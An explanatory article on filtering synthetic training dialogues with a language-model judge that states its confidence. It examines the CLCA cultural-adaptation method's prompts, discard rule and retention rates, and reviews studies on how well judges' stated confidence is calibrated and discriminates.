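# Filtering synthetic training dialogues with a language-model judge that states its confidence, and how reliable the filter is

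## What are synthetic training dialogues, and why do language models filter them?

A synthetic training dialogue is a conversation written by one or more language models and used to train a model. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting each piece from everything before it. It picks up most of its knowledge in a long first stage of training on web pages, books and other documents. In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers use far fewer examples. They show the model conversations of the kind they want and adjust its internal numbers to make the replies in them more probable. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) describe this stage as useful mainly for teaching a model to follow instructions and to answer in a particular style. Because the model learns by imitation, it can pick up the examples' faults as well as their merits.

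Real conversations are expensive to collect and often private, and they may not cover the people and situations a developer has in mind. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) gives these reasons for having models write the conversations instead.

### How two models write a conversation

A common way to make synthetic dialogues is to give each of two models a character to play. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) uses such dialogues in its training method, CLCA, which aims to make small models answer survey questions more as people in Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico do. Each scenario has a setting, two character profiles (name, age, gender, occupation) and a private goal for each character. Each model gets the setting and the basic facts about both characters, but only its own character's goal and secrets. In one Chinese scenario,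 a shopping-mall security guard wants to help a tourist find the restroom while keeping the crowd moving, and the tourist wants to get there as fast as possible. The models take turns until the conversation is over. CLCA then trains on each conversation twice, once from each character's side.

The model that writes the dialogues, the generator, can fail in several ways. In their instructions for grading quality, Liu and colleagues list many repeated sentences towards the end and content that departs from the setting. They also warn of stereotypes and caricature, a risk in their own set-up because the generator's instructions describe each country in a handful of phrases such as "highly hierarchical" or "moderately collective". When they tried a different generator, Qwen2.5 32B, some conversations mixed languages.

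Luo and Laban describe failures that come from having two models talk to each other. A model may drift away from its assigned personality, lose track of which speaker it is, or start to mirror its partner's language and opinions, which they call echoing. They trace part of the problem to the transcript, because a plain running text doesn't make clear to each model which lines are its own. Rewriting the history from each speaker's point of view removed echoing in their human checks and reduced drift but didn't eliminate it.

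Synthetic dialogues can also lack variety. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both speakers were copies of one model, the debates ended in a style and content typical of that model, largely regardless of the topic. A long list of scenarios may therefore yield less diverse data than its length suggests. The CLCA dialogues average only five to seven turns, so they have less room to converge in this way.

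A small test in *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that bad examples can hurt a model's training. The paper presents a benchmark of conversation pairs with deliberately planted flaws. Tang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to spot the flaws, using equal numbers of pairs from bands of different difficulty. The model trained on the hardest band, where wrong labels were most common, scored less than half as well as the one trained on the easiest. Difficulty and noise rose together, so noise may not explain the whole loss.

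### Why a model does the reading

Most projects generate too many dialogues for people to read them all and throw out the bad ones. Luo and Laban generated 45,000 conversations of up to 50 utterances each. At two minutes per conversation, one reader would need 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. Patel and colleagues produced over a billion question-and-answer pairs.

Developers therefore use a language model, called a judge, to read the dialogues. The judge receives a dialogue and written criteria, and returns a score or a verdict such as good or bad. In CLCA, the judge also states its confidence, which helps decide which dialogues to remove. The retention rate is the share of generated dialogues that the filter keeps.

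The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes a strict version of this filtering. The developers had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, write reasoning and answers for large collections of prompts. The same model then graded each response from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the developers kept only responses that scored 5 on every scale. For conversations with two exchanges, the judge graded each turn separately, and when the second failed, the developers kept the first alone. After this filter and two earlier ones, for format and for questions about the model itself, one set of 50,000 mathematics prompts yielded between 27,040 and 35,774 usable samples, depending on how much reasoning the developers had asked for. *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific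 LLMs* (2026) also uses gpt-oss-120b as the judge, for multi-turn dialogues on Japanese finance, but filters them by their average score across several criteria.

### Grading one dialogue or choosing between two

A filter has to grade each dialogue on its own. CLCA's judge reads one conversation at a time and labels it good or bad, without comparing it to another. The validator in *AgenticAI-DialogGen* (2026) likewise scores each conversation separately for topic and quality, checking for drift, repetitive phrasing and weak engagement.

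Much of the evidence about judges comes from a different task, in which the judge picks the better of two texts. According to *JudgeArena* (2026), such benchmarks have become the default cheap substitute for human preference rankings. They suit developers who train on preference data, which pairs a better and a worse reply to the same prompt, but they are weaker evidence of whether a judge can hold an absolute standard across thousands of unrelated conversations.

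A language model can be much better at choosing between two responses when it compares them directly than when it scores each one alone. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of responses using both methods. When GPT-5 scored each response alone from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, and choosing by score captured 21.1% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. When it compared the responses directly, ties fell to 3.9% and the captured improvement rose to 61.2%. The separate scores were evidently too coarse to reflect many of the differences GPT-5 could detect.

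A filter never needs to rank two acceptable dialogues, so ties between them do no harm. Coarse scores matter when a bad dialogue gets the same score as a good one, because then no cut-off can separate them. Tang and colleagues measured something close to this by having 21 judges score sound and flawed conversations one at a time on a 10-point scale. The average gap between sound and flawed conversations was more than four points for the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and less than one point for the weakest three. The ranking of judges by single scores was similar to their ranking by direct comparison, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the same order).

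The judge in both Japanese projects, gpt-oss-120b, came 20th of the 21 in the main direct-comparison test, which is a little worrying. That test was harder than filtering in one respect, because a judge got credit only if it also found the flawed turn and named the type of flaw.

### How the judge is related to the generator

Three arrangements are in use, and they carry different risks of bias.

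- The generator judges itself. LLM-jp-4 is an example, with gpt-oss-120b both writing and grading.
- A related model judges. Patel and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write about 100,000 examples and trained a much smaller Llama model on them. The small model then wrote new examples, and the large one graded them. For the final dataset they switched to a separate off-the-shelf judge and kept pairs that scored at least 4 out of 5.
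- An unrelated model judges. In CLCA, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B writes the conversations and OpenAI's GPT-4 grades them. The separation is incomplete, though, because Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4 to adapt scenarios to each culture. GPT-4 therefore checks some conversations against settings that it helped to write.

The first arrangement risks self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own text higher than the quality warrants. A related judge may also prefer text that resembles its own. Preference leakage is a further bias, towards models trained on data that the judge or a related model wrote.

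### Measuring a filter on 100 dialogues

Suppose qualified people have read 100 dialogues and decided which are bad. A judge then grades the same 100, and the filter discards the dialogues the judge calls bad. The numbers here are invented.

| | Judge discards | Judge keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Truly good | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of bad dialogues that the filter removes, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The loss rate is the share of good dialogues that it removes, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Purity is the share of kept dialogues that are good, here 76 of 84, or about 90%, up from 80% before filtering. Purity depends on both the judge and how many dialogues were bad before filtering.

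Research papers more often report precision and recall. If "bad" is the label of interest, precision is the share of discarded dialogues that were bad (12 of 16, or 75%), and recall is the catch rate (60%). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. If "good" is the label of interest, precision is the purity, recall is the share of good dialogues that the filter keeps (95%), and F1 is 0.93. The same judge can therefore get either F1 score on the same dialogues, so the score means little unless the reader knows which label it describes.

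Plain agreement between judge and people is 88%, from 12 correct discards and 76 correct keeps. That sounds impressive until one notices that a judge that kept everything would score 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement would arise by chance. The judge calls 16% of the dialogues bad and the people call 20% bad. If the two sets of labels had no connection, they would coincide on "bad" in 0.16 × 0.20 = 3.2% of cases and on "good" in 0.84 × 0.80 = 67.2%, together 70.4%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

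(0.88 − 0.704) ÷ (1 − 0.704) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The judge that keeps everything would get 0. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of criteria, but their kappa was 0.75.

Catch rates from real filters are harder to obtain, because people have to label the discarded material too. *DKL* (2026) reports one for question-and-answer pairs that developers had drawn from books. A Llama 3.1 70B judge scored each pair from 1 to 10, and the filter kept only those that scored 10. It removed about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed. On the full data, it cut one book's set by nearly a third, from 2,269 pairs to 1,554. The catch rate is respectable, but the removed pairs could also include many sound ones, and a loss rate would be needed to find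 out.

### What it would mean for the judge to be a valid proxy

Liu and colleagues say they use the judge "as a proxy for data quality". The phrase can mean two things, and each needs its own test.

One meaning of reliability is agreement with qualified people. Any careful reader can judge repetition, but judging whether a dialogue fits Mexican or Japanese norms takes members of that culture. How far these people agree with one another limits how much agreement we can expect from a language-model judge. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a Qwen judge chose between alternative final replies in about 105,000 synthetic conversations, and it agreed with each human rater roughly as often as the raters agreed with one another. The paper also cautions that a judge can give the same answer across repeated votes without reflecting human preferences.

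Comparisons with human agreement are easy to get wrong. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examines three benchmarks on which judges had seemed to do better than people on contested items. When it compared judges and human raters against a matched baseline, the humans did better overall on all three.

The other, practical meaning is that models trained on the filtered dialogues are better than models trained on unfiltered ones. The judge that did the filtering must not also measure which models are better. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) uses one judge both to select the synthetic conversations and to score the benchmark, so a higher score might show only that the trained model has learned that judge's preferences. CLCA avoids this by comparing the trained models' answers with human answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll.

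A filter can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A judge that assesses Japanese manners poorly might still improve the trained model by removing repetitive conversations. Another judge might agree closely with human readers but discard so many conversations that too few remain for training.

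## How does a confidence-based filter decide which dialogues to discard?

In a confidence-based filter, the judge gives a verdict on each dialogue and states how confident it is. A fixed rule then uses both to decide whether to keep or discard the dialogue. A lenient rule discards a dialogue only when the judge is confident that it is bad, so doubtful cases stay in, while a strict rule discards them by requiring confident approval. CLCA's rule is lenient, although CLCA ended up with only about a quarter of its dialogues.

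### How the dialogues reach the judge

Liu and colleagues started with role-play scenarios from SOTOPIA-π, an earlier project on training models in social skills, and had GPT-4 adapt them to each of the five cultures. They instructed GPT-4 to change the names, occupations, setting, goals and secrets until the scene could believably happen in the named culture. For example, Anthony becomes Henrik or Kenji, and a bar in London becomes a teahouse in Suzhou. The goals and secrets also had to help start or resolve a conflict. Liu and colleagues generated more scenarios from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday social norms, and the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to national customs.

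Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B then play the characters, always in English, regardless of the characters' culture. The models' instructions include cultural profiles, which Liu and colleagues wrote by converting each country's scores on two cross-cultural frameworks into phrases. The profile for Japan includes "moderately hierarchical", "high uncertainty avoidance" and "uttermost secular".

Each scenario runs twice, and the GPT-4 judge filters the resulting dialogues. A model then labels the intention behind each turn of the remaining dialogues, and CLCA trains on both the dialogues and the labels. Because the labels are added after filtering, the judge doesn't check them. If a bad dialogue passes the filter, CLCA can learn to imitate it and can also learn from doubtful intention labels based on it.

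### The three prompts

GPT-4 judges each dialogue using three prompts. The culture prompt includes the dialogue, basic information about the participants and the name of the culture, and asks whether the conversation aligns with that culture. GPT-4 must choose "aligned to the culture" or "not aligned to the culture".

The prompt gives no criteria for this choice. Llama had a profile to work from, but the judge, GPT-4, gets only a name and has to rely on what it learned about Mexico or Germany in training. Llama could follow its profile closely and still write something that GPT-4 judges foreign to the culture. If both models share a stereotype, GPT-4 could also approve it.

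The quality prompt supplies the same information about the participants and asks for a label of "good" or "bad". It does give criteria, namely the repetition and departures from the setting mentioned earlier. However, the template has slots for the participants' details and the dialogue, but none for the setting. Unless the participants' details include the setting, the judge has to infer from the conversation where it was supposed to take place. The prompt also doesn't mention the mixing of languages or confusion between speakers. GPT-4 may penalise these anyway, but the prompt doesn't tell it to.

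In the last step, the critique prompt, the judge receives the dialogue and the previous judgements, critiques those judgements, and gives a "meta label" of good or bad. The meaning of a bad label is unclear. In the prompt, the label is for "the conversation's alignment with the culture", which would make the critique a second cultural verdict, reached after the judge has seen the earlier ones. In the main text, however, Liu and colleagues describe the step as a critique of "the quality of evaluation", which suggests that "bad" means the earlier verdicts were wrong. The prompt's wording makes better sense of the discard rule, because the earlier verdicts might have been wrong by being too harsh, and that would be a strange reason to discard a dialogue.

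The judge must give one of three confidence levels with every label: "very confident", "confident" or "not sure". The prompts don't define these levels, so a judge could reasonably take "confident" to mean that it is right nine times in ten, or only that it is more likely right than wrong.

All three prompts also tell the judge to give only the numbers of its choices and not to explain. This has awkward consequences for the critique:

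- The earlier verdicts probably arrive without reasons, so the judge has bare labels to criticise.
- The critique prompt forbids explanation and then asks for a critique anyway, on the last line of the answer. GPT-4 has therefore committed itself to a label and a confidence level before it writes any criticism.
- The critique prompt leaves out the participants' details. In CLCA's shopping-mall scene, one intention label explains the security guard's courtesy by the tourist's greater age. A judge that doesn't know the ages can't check that.

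### The rule, and four invented dialogues

CLCA discards a dialogue if either of these holds, and otherwise keeps it:

1. The quality label is "bad" with high confidence.
2. The critique's label is "bad" with high confidence.

The culture verdict doesn't appear in the rule. It can influence the outcome only by influencing the critique.

Four invented cases illustrate how the filter decides. In Osaka, two neighbours settle a noise complaint and then thank each other in nearly identical sentences for five turns. In Hamburg, two colleagues have a fluent conversation that the judge labels un-German. In Puebla, a customer and a mechanic argue fluently over a bill, but the judge reports doubt that the exchange fits Mexican norms. In Leeds, a pub chat turns into what might be a contract negotiation, and the judge gives no clear verdict on whether this counts as leaving the setting.

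Liu and colleagues don't say whether "confident" counts as high confidence, so the table gives the outcome under both readings.

| Dialogue | Culture verdict | Quality verdict | Critique | Only "very confident" is high | "Confident" is also high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | aligned, confident | bad, very confident | good, confident | discard | discard |
| Hamburg | not aligned, very confident | good, confident | good, confident | keep | keep |
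| Puebla | not aligned, confident | good, very confident | bad, confident | keep | discard |
| Leeds | aligned, confident | bad, not sure | bad, not sure | keep | keep |

The filter discards the Osaka dialogue because of its quality verdict alone. The dialogue's critique label was good, but one bad label is enough for the filter to discard a dialogue.

The Hamburg dialogue is the most surprising case, because the filter keeps it even though the judge is very confident that it doesn't fit the culture. This is strange for a method meant for cultural adaptation, since the culture prompt is the only one that directly addresses cultural fit. The culture prompt has no criteria, which could be a reason to trust it less than the others, but the critique can discard a dialogue by itself and has no cultural criteria either.

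The filter keeps the Leeds dialogue despite its two bad labels because the judge was unsure of both. A human editor might well be concerned by two uncertain bad labels, but the rule doesn't add them up. It also ignores confidence in a good label, so "good, not sure" has the same effect as "good, very confident".

### What the confidence requirement does to the data

Requiring high confidence as well as a bad verdict can't increase the number of dialogues a filter discards, provided that asking for confidence doesn't change the verdicts. The catch rate and the loss rate therefore both fall or stay the same. Adding the critique as a second ground for discarding can only raise these rates or leave them unchanged. CLCA makes both changes, so their net effect depends on how the judge behaves.

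The 100 dialogues from the previous section show the effect of requiring high confidence. The judge called 16 of them bad, 12 correctly and 4 by mistake. Suppose it was highly confident about 9 of the 12 and only 1 of the 4. Its confidence is then informative, because 90% of its confident bad labels are correct, against 50% of the unsure ones. If the filter discards only the ten confident cases, the loss rate drops from 5% to about 1%, but the catch rate also drops, from 60% to 45%. Purity falls slightly, from about 90% to 88%, because half of the six dialogues that the filter now keeps are bad.

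So even useful confidence statements don't necessarily make the kept data cleaner under this kind of rule. The data gets cleaner only if the dialogues kept because the judge stated low confidence include a larger share of good ones than the dialogues the filter would have kept anyway. The more certain benefit is a larger dataset with fewer good dialogues lost, which is a reasonable aim when dialogues are scarce, as they were in CLCA.

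### The missing definition of "high confidence"

Liu and colleagues don't specify in their paper or on their project page which confidence words count as high. The Puebla dialogue shows that this undefined threshold can change the result.

If only "very confident" counts, the judge must choose the strongest of three options for the filter to discard a dialogue labelled bad. If "confident" counts too, the filter keeps such a dialogue only when the judge answers "not sure". The effect of the confidence question then depends on how often GPT-4 gave that answer. If it hardly ever did, the question had almost no influence on the CLCA data, and the filter was in practice an ordinary good-or-bad filter with a second opinion.

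The paper doesn't report how often the judge used each confidence word, so the published results can't settle the matter. It links to a code repository, which is worth checking for the threshold before copying the rule from the text. The paper also identifies the judge only as "a GPT-4 model", and two versions of GPT-4 could use the three confidence words differently.

### How many dialogues survive

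Liu and colleagues report the number of scenarios for each culture and the number of dialogues left after filtering. They generated data twice per scenario. The retention rates below assume that every run produced a dialogue and that every dialogue went through the filter.

| Culture | Scenarios | Dialogues generated | Dialogues kept | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 225 | 450 | 107 | 24% |
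| Germany | 208 | 416 | 85 | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 193 | 386 | 143 | 37% |
| Mexico | 221 | 442 | 105 | 24% |
| Japan | 209 | 418 | 69 | 17% |
| Total | 1,056 | 2,112 | 509 | 24% |

About three-quarters of the dialogues were lost, which is surprisingly many for a rule that keeps dialogues when the judge is unsure. If the filter caused all the losses, GPT-4 gave about 1,600 dialogues a confident "bad" on quality, on the critique or on both. Either Llama 3.1 70B wrote many poor conversations or GPT-4 judged harshly, and the counts don't show which.

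There is another possibility. Liu and colleagues may have generated each scenario twice to have a spare, and kept at most one dialogue from each. The paper doesn't describe such a step, but the numbers allow it, because every culture has fewer kept dialogues than scenarios. In that case 509 of the 1,056 scenarios, or 48%, produced a usable dialogue. If the two runs of a scenario passed or failed independently, the chance *p* that a single dialogue passed would satisfy

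1 − (1 − *p*)² = 0.48

which gives a *p* of about 28%. If the two runs always passed or failed together, *p* would be 48%. The judge would then have been less severe than the table suggests, though it would still have rejected more than half of what it read.

Under either account, at least 547 scenarios have no dialogue in the training data. For Japan, at least 140 of 209 scenarios have none. The list of scenarios is therefore a poor guide to the range of situations the models were trained on.

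British dialogues were more than twice as likely to pass the filter as Japanese ones. Those that passed were also longer, averaging about 7.0 turns against 5.4 for the Japanese dialogues, so the final data contains roughly 1,000 British turns and 370 Japanese ones. Llama may have written worse Japanese scenes, or GPT-4 may have judged them more harshly, in which case the filter discarded some dialogues it should have kept.

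Liu and colleagues don't report how many dialogues were discarded because of the quality verdict and how many because of the critique. If the quality verdict caused nearly all the discards, CLCA's filter mostly checked for repetition and drift, and the cultural steps had little effect. If the critique caused most of them, the kept data reflects GPT-4's idea of each culture. The judge's outputs must already contain the information needed to count the discards under each condition and the overlap between them.

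The filter's losses also depended on the generator. When Liu and colleagues replaced Llama with Qwen2.5 32B, the filter left a smaller training set, though they don't say how much smaller. The filter may have been responding to a real fault, since some of the Qwen conversations mixed languages. Liu and colleagues also found that the filtered Llama dialogues trained a better model than the unfiltered ones, which suggests that discarding so many dialogues did some good. However, their small human check doesn't compare kept dialogues with discarded ones, so it doesn't show how often the filter discarded good dialogues.

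### Other filters that use stated confidence

The rule most similar to CLCA's appears in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), by Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple. They generated user queries to train a small model to recognise unsafe requests. Each query has an initial label, safe or unsafe. Several language models then judge the query and state their confidence. If the majority verdict contradicts the initial label with confidence above a threshold, the filter discards the query.

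As in CLCA, the filter removes an item if the judges object to it confidently, but not if they object hesitantly. A further rule removes any query labelled unsafe that the judges fail to recognise as unsafe, whatever their confidence. Low confidence can therefore prevent removal only for queries labelled safe. This asymmetry may be sensible, since a harmless query labelled unsafe could teach the classifier to block ordinary requests. Ilin and colleagues don't give the threshold or explain how they combine the confidence of several judges, so their rule is no easier to reproduce than CLCA's.

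The opposite default appears in a method called SynUC. Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, wanted to train a small model to notice when a user's new request clashes with an earlier one. In their example, a user plans a trip for a wife and children and then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. SynUC takes real chatbot conversations and, for the conflict examples, writes a follow-up request that clashes with something the user has already asked for. It then verifies each example in two stages:

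1. The verifier checks that the old requirement and the new one really conflict in the intended way, and that the new request expresses this conflict.
2. The verifier extracts the requirements from the new request afresh and compares them with the whole conversation, in case the intended label fails in the wider context.

The verifier also gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. The filter keeps an example only if it passes the checks and the score is at least 80. It therefore discards examples that the verifier approves with low confidence, whereas CLCA keeps examples that the judge objects to with low confidence.

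Of 3,192 generated examples, 388 failed verification and another 317 fell below the confidence threshold. The filter kept the remaining 2,487, or 78% of the total. That is more than three times CLCA's rate, even though this filter's rule looks much stricter. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison of quality, but the contrast shows that a filter's default is a poor guide to how much data it will remove. The amount depends far more on what the generator writes and how readily the judge flags problems.

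Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of the confidence threshold. Removing it lowered the fully trained model's F1 score only from 81.0% to 80.6%, which is within the 95% margin of error of 0.6 points that they report for the full method. The threshold mattered more when they stopped after the first stage of training, where the model caught 77.2% of implicit conflicts without it and 82.2% with it. Replacing the requirement-by-requirement check with a single check of the finished example lowered F1 much more, to 59.2%.

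This comparison somewhat disadvantages the threshold, which acted only on examples that had already passed verification. Still, it suggests that developers should first give the judge something definite to check, and then consider its confidence. SynUC's verifier is told which two requirements should clash, and CLCA's judge is given the name of a culture.

*Bridging Reasoning and Action* (2026) offers similar evidence from a different problem. It presents a system for task-oriented dialogue, such as booking or customer service, in which a language model infers useful knowledge from the conversation. One variant accepts the model's output only when the model states a confidence above 0.85. This worked better than having no check, but worse than a procedure in which the model cross-examines the output in two roles. Adjusting the threshold during training let more correct output through, but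 the variant still performed worse than cross-examination.

A filter can have options other than keeping or discarding a doubtful dialogue. Subramanian and Verma (2025), in *Modular Techniques for Synthetic Long-Context Data Generation*, describe an optional step that sends responses with low-confidence scores to a second review, or has the generator rewrite them with instructions aimed at the error. The judge takes no part in generation. This step would suit the Leeds dialogue, where the judge flagged a possible fault it couldn't confirm, but it takes more computation, and the second review needs some advantage over the first.

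*AgenticAI-DialogGen* uses quality scores instead of stated confidence, and has a model revise any conversation that scores too low. If the revision is malformed, for instance because turns are missing, the system goes back to the original, so a conversation that failed the check can enter the dataset unchanged.

Developers can also specify in the prompt what evidence each range of confidence requires. In *Beyond Individual Personas* (2026), a judge accepts or rejects proposed rules about how people behave in conversation, such as a rule that speakers with one habit tend to have another. The judge should accept a rule with a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99 only if the statistics are strong and all three example conversations support the rule. If the evidence is mixed, its confidence should be between 0.45 and 0.65. The judge must also justify its decision in one sentence that cites the evidence.

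A number produced this way is closer to a score on a marking scheme than to a report of how sure the judge is. That may well be an advantage for filtering, because another reader can look at the same evidence and check whether the judge chose the right range. A reader can't check CLCA's "very confident" this way, and can learn how reliable it is only by comparing the judge's verdicts with correct ones.

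## How far can a judge's stated confidence be trusted?

A judge's stated confidence can be reliable in two ways. It is well calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right, so that 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if confident verdicts are right more often than doubtful ones, whatever numbers or words the judge uses. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other. A filter that discards a dialogue when the judge's confidence exceeds a threshold depends mainly on discrimination.

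### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers group the verdicts into bands by stated confidence and take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts:

ECE = sum over all bands of (verdicts in the band ÷ all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

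Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. It states 95% confidence in 60 of them and gets 48 right (80%). It states 70% confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%). Then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.70| = 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13

or 13 percentage points. This judge is overconfident in both bands.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and confidence unrelated to correctness gives 0.5. The judge in the example has an AUROC of about 0.62.

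If the judge had stated a constant confidence of 72%, equal to its overall accuracy, its ECE would be zero. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and a filter could not use its confidence to tell dialogues apart. If the judge had instead lowered every stated confidence by 15 points, its ECE would drop from 13 points to 2, but a filter with a threshold 15 points lower would discard the same dialogues as before.

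*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) also argues that, for models that answer only when confident enough, the scores have to rank answers well but needn't be calibrated probabilities. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, however, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) call AUROC, a measure of ranking, less interpretable and less useful for deployment than calibration. They have a point when there are no labelled dialogues for choosing the threshold. A developer who discards dialogues that the judge is 90% confident are bad, and hopes that only one discard in ten is a mistake, needs the judge to be right about 90% of the time when it states that confidence.

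CLCA's rule uses confidence only when the label is "bad", so it works only if confident "bad" labels are right more often than hesitant ones, as they were in the earlier example of 100 dialogues. A judge could have a good overall AUROC merely because it is confident in its "good" labels, which are usually right, and hesitant in its "bad" ones. Most of the evidence on judges' confidence comes from tests in which the judge picks the better of two texts. These tests can't reveal this problem, because the judge never labels a text "bad".

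### The precedent for CLCA

Liu and colleagues cite *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) as a precedent for asking the judge how sure it is. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4 and three other models descriptions of real people and asked which of two answers each person had preferred. The models also stated their certainty from 1 to 100, with 80 or more counted as high. Dong and colleagues expected many descriptions to be too thin to support a prediction (knowing that someone is a doctor is little help in predicting their favourite drink) and hoped that the models would state low certainty in those cases.

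On OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, GPT-4's stated certainty was somewhat informative. It was right on 80% of the 480 high-certainty items and 60% of the other 2,535. When Dong and colleagues cut the description of each respondent to its least relevant feature, the number of high-certainty items fell from 480 to 10, as it should when the judge has so little relevant information. On PRISM, a set of people's preferences between chatbot replies, the same cut reduced the number only from 120 to 92.

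On OpinionQA, GPT-3.5's certainty did not help identify its correct answers. It was highly certain about 97% of the items and was right on 57% of those, compared with 58% of the rest.

The four models also used the scale very differently. On OpinionQA, 97% of GPT-3.5's verdicts met the confidence threshold of 80, compared with 45% of Llama 3 70B's and 16% of GPT-4's. Cohere's Command R+ met it on only two of 3,015 items. A threshold that works for one judge can therefore be meaningless for another, and the same is probably true of confidence words.

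Dong and colleagues also report that GPT-4 did better than people on high-certainty items, but the comparison is small. GPT-4 was right on 38 of its 48 high-certainty items, and a majority vote of three annotators was right on 30 of their 42. Over all 300 items, GPT-4 was right on 62% and the annotators on 63%.

### Overconfidence on hard comparisons

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs of responses to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One response in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error. The judge picks the response it considers better, gives a confidence from 0 to 100 and then explains its choice.

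GPT-4o judged 49.7% of the pairs correctly and had an ECE of 39 points. The best-calibrated judge, Qwen3-235B, judged 77.4% correctly and still had an ECE of 12 points.

Six of the 14 judges scored below 50%, the accuracy that random guessing would normally get on a choice between two responses, and Mistral-Nemo scored only 20.3%. JudgeBench's scoring rule probably explains this. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) shows the judge each pair twice, swapping the order, because judges often favour a response for its position. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the pair counts as wrong, so random guessing would be right on only 25% of pairs.

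Tian and colleagues don't state whether they kept this rule. If they did, the ECE of 39 points overstates GPT-4o's overconfidence, because it compares the model's confidence in one verdict with its accuracy over two. A judge that is right on 70.5% of single verdicts, with independent errors, would be right both times on 49.7% of pairs. GPT-4o's average confidence can't have been above about 89%, so the gap for single verdicts would be at most 18 or 19 points. Real errors aren't independent, so this correction is rough, but it could halve the 39-point figure.

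The results for GPT-4.1 show why ECE alone is not enough to assess a filter. The model was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 26 points and an overall accuracy of 63%. But it was right on 83% of the pairs where its stated confidence was above 90 or below 10. Those pairs made up 38% of the total, which implies an accuracy of about 51% on the rest. (A judge has little reason to state a confidence below 10 when it has just picked the better response.) A developer could use this difference in accuracy to filter dialogues despite the poor calibration.

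The threshold mattered a great deal, however. When Tian and colleagues widened each extreme from 10 points to 15, the share of pairs that qualified rose from 38% to 74%, and accuracy on them dropped from 83% to 69%. Whether "confident" counts as high confidence in CLCA could easily make as large a difference.

### Why overconfidence can look harmless

A judge that is always fairly confident will seem well calibrated on easy material, where it is usually right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this. The study tested several judges, including J1-Llama-8B, a small model trained specifically to judge, on JudgeBench and on RewardBench, an easier benchmark made up largely of chat responses.

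On RewardBench this judge was right 84.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.7 points, which is almost perfect calibration. On JudgeBench it was right 54.9% of the time, barely better than chance, and its ECE was 26.3 points. If it was overconfident throughout JudgeBench, its average confidence there was about 81%, compared with about 84% on RewardBench, even though its accuracy was almost 30 points lower.

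A developer who checks a judge on obviously good and obviously bad dialogues could be misled in the same way. The judge's confidence would look trustworthy, and the filter would then rely on it for the subtle cases.

These results also support the explanation that accuracies in Tian and colleagues' study were low because the scoring rule required a judge to be right in both orders. In Radharapu and colleagues' test, a Llama 70B judge was right on 64.4% of JudgeBench comparisons. If its errors in the two orders were independent, it would be right in both on about 41% of pairs, close to the 42% that Tian and colleagues report for Llama 3.3 70B. The judge's ECE was 14.5 points in Radharapu and colleagues' test, against 47 in Tian and colleagues' study. The two studies used different prompts, and Radharapu and colleagues' judges reasoned before giving a verdict, so the scoring rule may not explain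 the whole difference.

### Alternatives to asking the judge

Radharapu and colleagues compared stated confidence with two other ways of estimating how likely a verdict is to be correct.

- In repeated sampling, the judge answers the same question ten times, and the share of votes for the winning answer serves as its confidence.
- A linear probe is a simple formula that reads the judge's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Radharapu and colleagues trained each probe on 4,000 verdicts that they knew to be right or wrong, so that it would predict whether a new verdict is right.

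Repeated sampling costs about ten times as much and didn't reliably improve calibration. With Qwen 32B as the judge, it cut the ECE on human preferences from 19 points to about 7, but raised it on JudgeBench from 11 to about 20. A Llama 70B judge became worse calibrated on both, because it tended to repeat its mistakes across samples.

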